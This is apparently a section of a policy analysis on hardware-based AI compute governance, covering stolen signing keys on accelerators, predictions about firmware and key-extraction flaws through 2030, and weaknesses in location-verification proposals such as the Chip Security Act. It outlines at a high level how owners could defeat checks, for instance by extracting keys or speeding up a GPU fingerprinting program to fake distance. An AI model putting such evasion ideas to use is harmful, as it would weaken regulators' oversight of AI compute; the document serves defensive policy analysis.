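### How long a stolen key stays useful

Two hypothetical chips each stay in service for 48 months. On both, attackers find a new flaw that exposes the signing key in months 12, 20, 28 and 36, and the vendor fixes each flaw three months later. One chip's key never changes, so an attacker who copies it in month 12 can forge reports for the remaining 36 months. The other chip gets a new key with every fix, and the regulator accepts only reports signed with the newest key, so attackers can forge reports for three months after each discovery, or 12 months in total.

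Both chips had four flaws, so they would rate equally by number of flaws. But the advantage of renewable keys depends on the root seed staying secret. If the flaw in month 28 exposes the seed, attackers can forge reports from then until the chip retires, and the total time they can do so rises from 12 months to 26. The H100's identity key is a similar weak point.

Revocation should be easier in large data centres than it was across AMD's scattered server customers. A regulator with a registry knows who holds each chip and can demand an update or a replacement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chip should stop working unless its owner installs new firmware regularly, such as every three months. If the keys were also renewable, this would limit how long most stolen keys stay useful.

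Revocation still works only if the regulator learns of the leak, and an owner who has copied the key from their own chip has good reason not to report it. Forced updates are the stronger remedy here because they don't depend on anyone reporting the theft, but they can't help once the root secret has leaked.

Attackers may also have too little time before an accelerator is replaced. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* puts the life of an AI accelerator at about three years and suggests that frequent replacement could limit the damage from any one attack. Five of the fourteen CPU cases became public within three years of the first affected product's launch.

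Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply a longer useful life. They estimate that a chip generation loses its value in frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears. If new generations appear every two years, a chip remains useful for 4.7 to 5.9 years after launch. Nine of the fourteen cases became public within 4.7 years and thirteen within 5.9. These counts include only known flaws, so they exaggerate the danger somewhat. Replacement also helps only if the new chip resists the old attack, and the voltage attack on the PSP worked on three generations in a row.

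### Four predictions

The case for expecting forged reports is strong where one compromised chip is enough, and weaker where an owner would have to hide hundreds of missing chips from a regulator who can recall them. The four predictions below run to the end of 2030 and cover data-centre accelerators that were on sale in 2026 and that outsiders can buy, mainly NVIDIA's and AMD's.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
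|---|---|---|
| A vendor or researcher discloses a new firmware flaw that lets an attacker run code on a security processor or misuse its privileges | Almost certain | No such disclosure, even though outsiders have published at least two detailed reviews of the firmware |
| Researchers find an exploitable boot ROM flaw that no update can remove | Likely | Independent teams read the boot ROMs of at least two generations and find no such flaw |
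| Somebody with physical access extracts an identity key or the secret behind it | Likely | At least two well-equipped teams publish serious attempts, and all of them fail |
| Nobody extracts such a key or secret using software alone | Slightly more likely than not | One published extraction |

The first three conditions require that someone has studied the chips, because a lack of results from unstudied chips would prove little. If nobody has done those studies by the end of 2030, the predictions will be untested.

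Firmware flaws are the safest prediction because both Intel and AMD were still fixing them in 2026. Boot ROM flaws are a less certain prediction because boot ROMs are small enough for a company to check thoroughly, and researchers have to get the code out of the chip before they can study it. But Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have each shipped at least one boot ROM with a serious flaw.

The physical attack is likely because voltage faults have worked on both the PSP and the A100's chip with cheap equipment. The main reason for doubt is that a chip can have defenses against these faults, such as repeating important checks. It isn't publicly known how well the H100 is defended.

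Extraction by software alone is the hardest to predict. It has happened on Milan, and on some Naples servers an attacker could install the necessary firmware remotely. Both attacks needed an old, flawed firmware version that the chip would still accept, so an accelerator with reliable rollback protection should be harder to attack this way. Software extraction would do the most harm to a system of regulation, because an owner could run it on thousands of chips without leaving physical marks.

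### What governance proposals assume about firmware

Proposals for regulating AI through its hardware differ in how much they rely on the firmware already in the chips. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let companies use on-site audits, certifications, or pings to a landmark server through "secure software or firmware enabled mechanisms". Audits can work even if the firmware is flawed, unlike pings, which depend on it.

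According to Avellar and Grunewald, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the bill was expected to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill doesn't require a kill switch or geofencing. A failed location check would therefore start an investigation while the chip kept working.

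Avellar and Grunewald would give each chip a secret key through a firmware update and store it in a TPM or something similar. They estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million, and that the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They discuss how an owner could delay replies, speed them up with private fibre links, or take over a landmark server. They don't discuss copying the key from the chip, although Jacob and colleagues had already extracted the secrets of AMD's firmware TPM. The random recalls in Avellar and Grunewald's scheme would catch some of the owners who copied a key.

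*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that location checks will work only if owners can't read their chips' keys. It recommends that designers retest existing security components, because engineers built them with a different attacker in mind.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tests a way to identify a GPU without the key. A program makes the parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. Tiny manufacturing differences affect that order, so it can serve as a fingerprint. Each check uses a new random number that changes the race, so an owner can't reuse an old answer. In a test on 24 NVIDIA H200s, one run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

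Timing is a problem for this method. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds. The chip could then be about 2,900 kilometres farther away without its response arriving late, because a signal can travel that distance and back through optical fibre in the time saved. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might speed up the program or simulate the GPU, and that they haven't tested whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age or change temperature.

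Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and found that policy papers often rely on hardware features without asking whether engineers can build them. But Ansari's account of commercial attackers may be too optimistic. Ansari expects them to attack mostly through software, and says that signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle stop them. SA-00086 and MilanLaunchy both got past such checks with firmware that the vendor had signed. Ansari also attributes voltage faults to better-resourced groups, though the PSP attack needed only cheap equipment.

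Other proposals depend on later improvements in hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends location checks and periodic authorisation through firmware updates. It says that these are "not intended to achieve perfect security" and predicts that newer chips will improve on them.

Petrie and colleagues design for attacks by the chip's owner. They would put the accelerator in an enclosure with an open-source processor that checks how the owner uses the accelerator. The enclosure would erase the keys if anyone tampered with it. Petrie and Aarne's requirements for the processor include secure boot with rollback protection and defences against voltage faults. Those are sensible lessons from the ME and the PSP, but BadFuse bypassed the rollback protection that AMD designed into SEV-SNP on Milan. Petrie and colleagues admit that early versions may have to compromise on security.

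For uses such as verifying a treaty, Petrie and Aarne think it would be enough if tampering with many chips left visible evidence. Ansari recommends the same standard and compares it to nuclear inspections. This standard is easier to meet than requiring a chip that nobody can break, and more realistic given the CPU record. It is weak against attacks like BadFuse, which change fuses inside the chip but leave no marks on the outside, so inspectors would also have to test whether the chip's keys still work.

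New hardware will take time to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators without such a processor would drop out of frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few guarantees or none. Until those chips are retired, any check on them has to rely on the security processors they already have or on in-person inspection.
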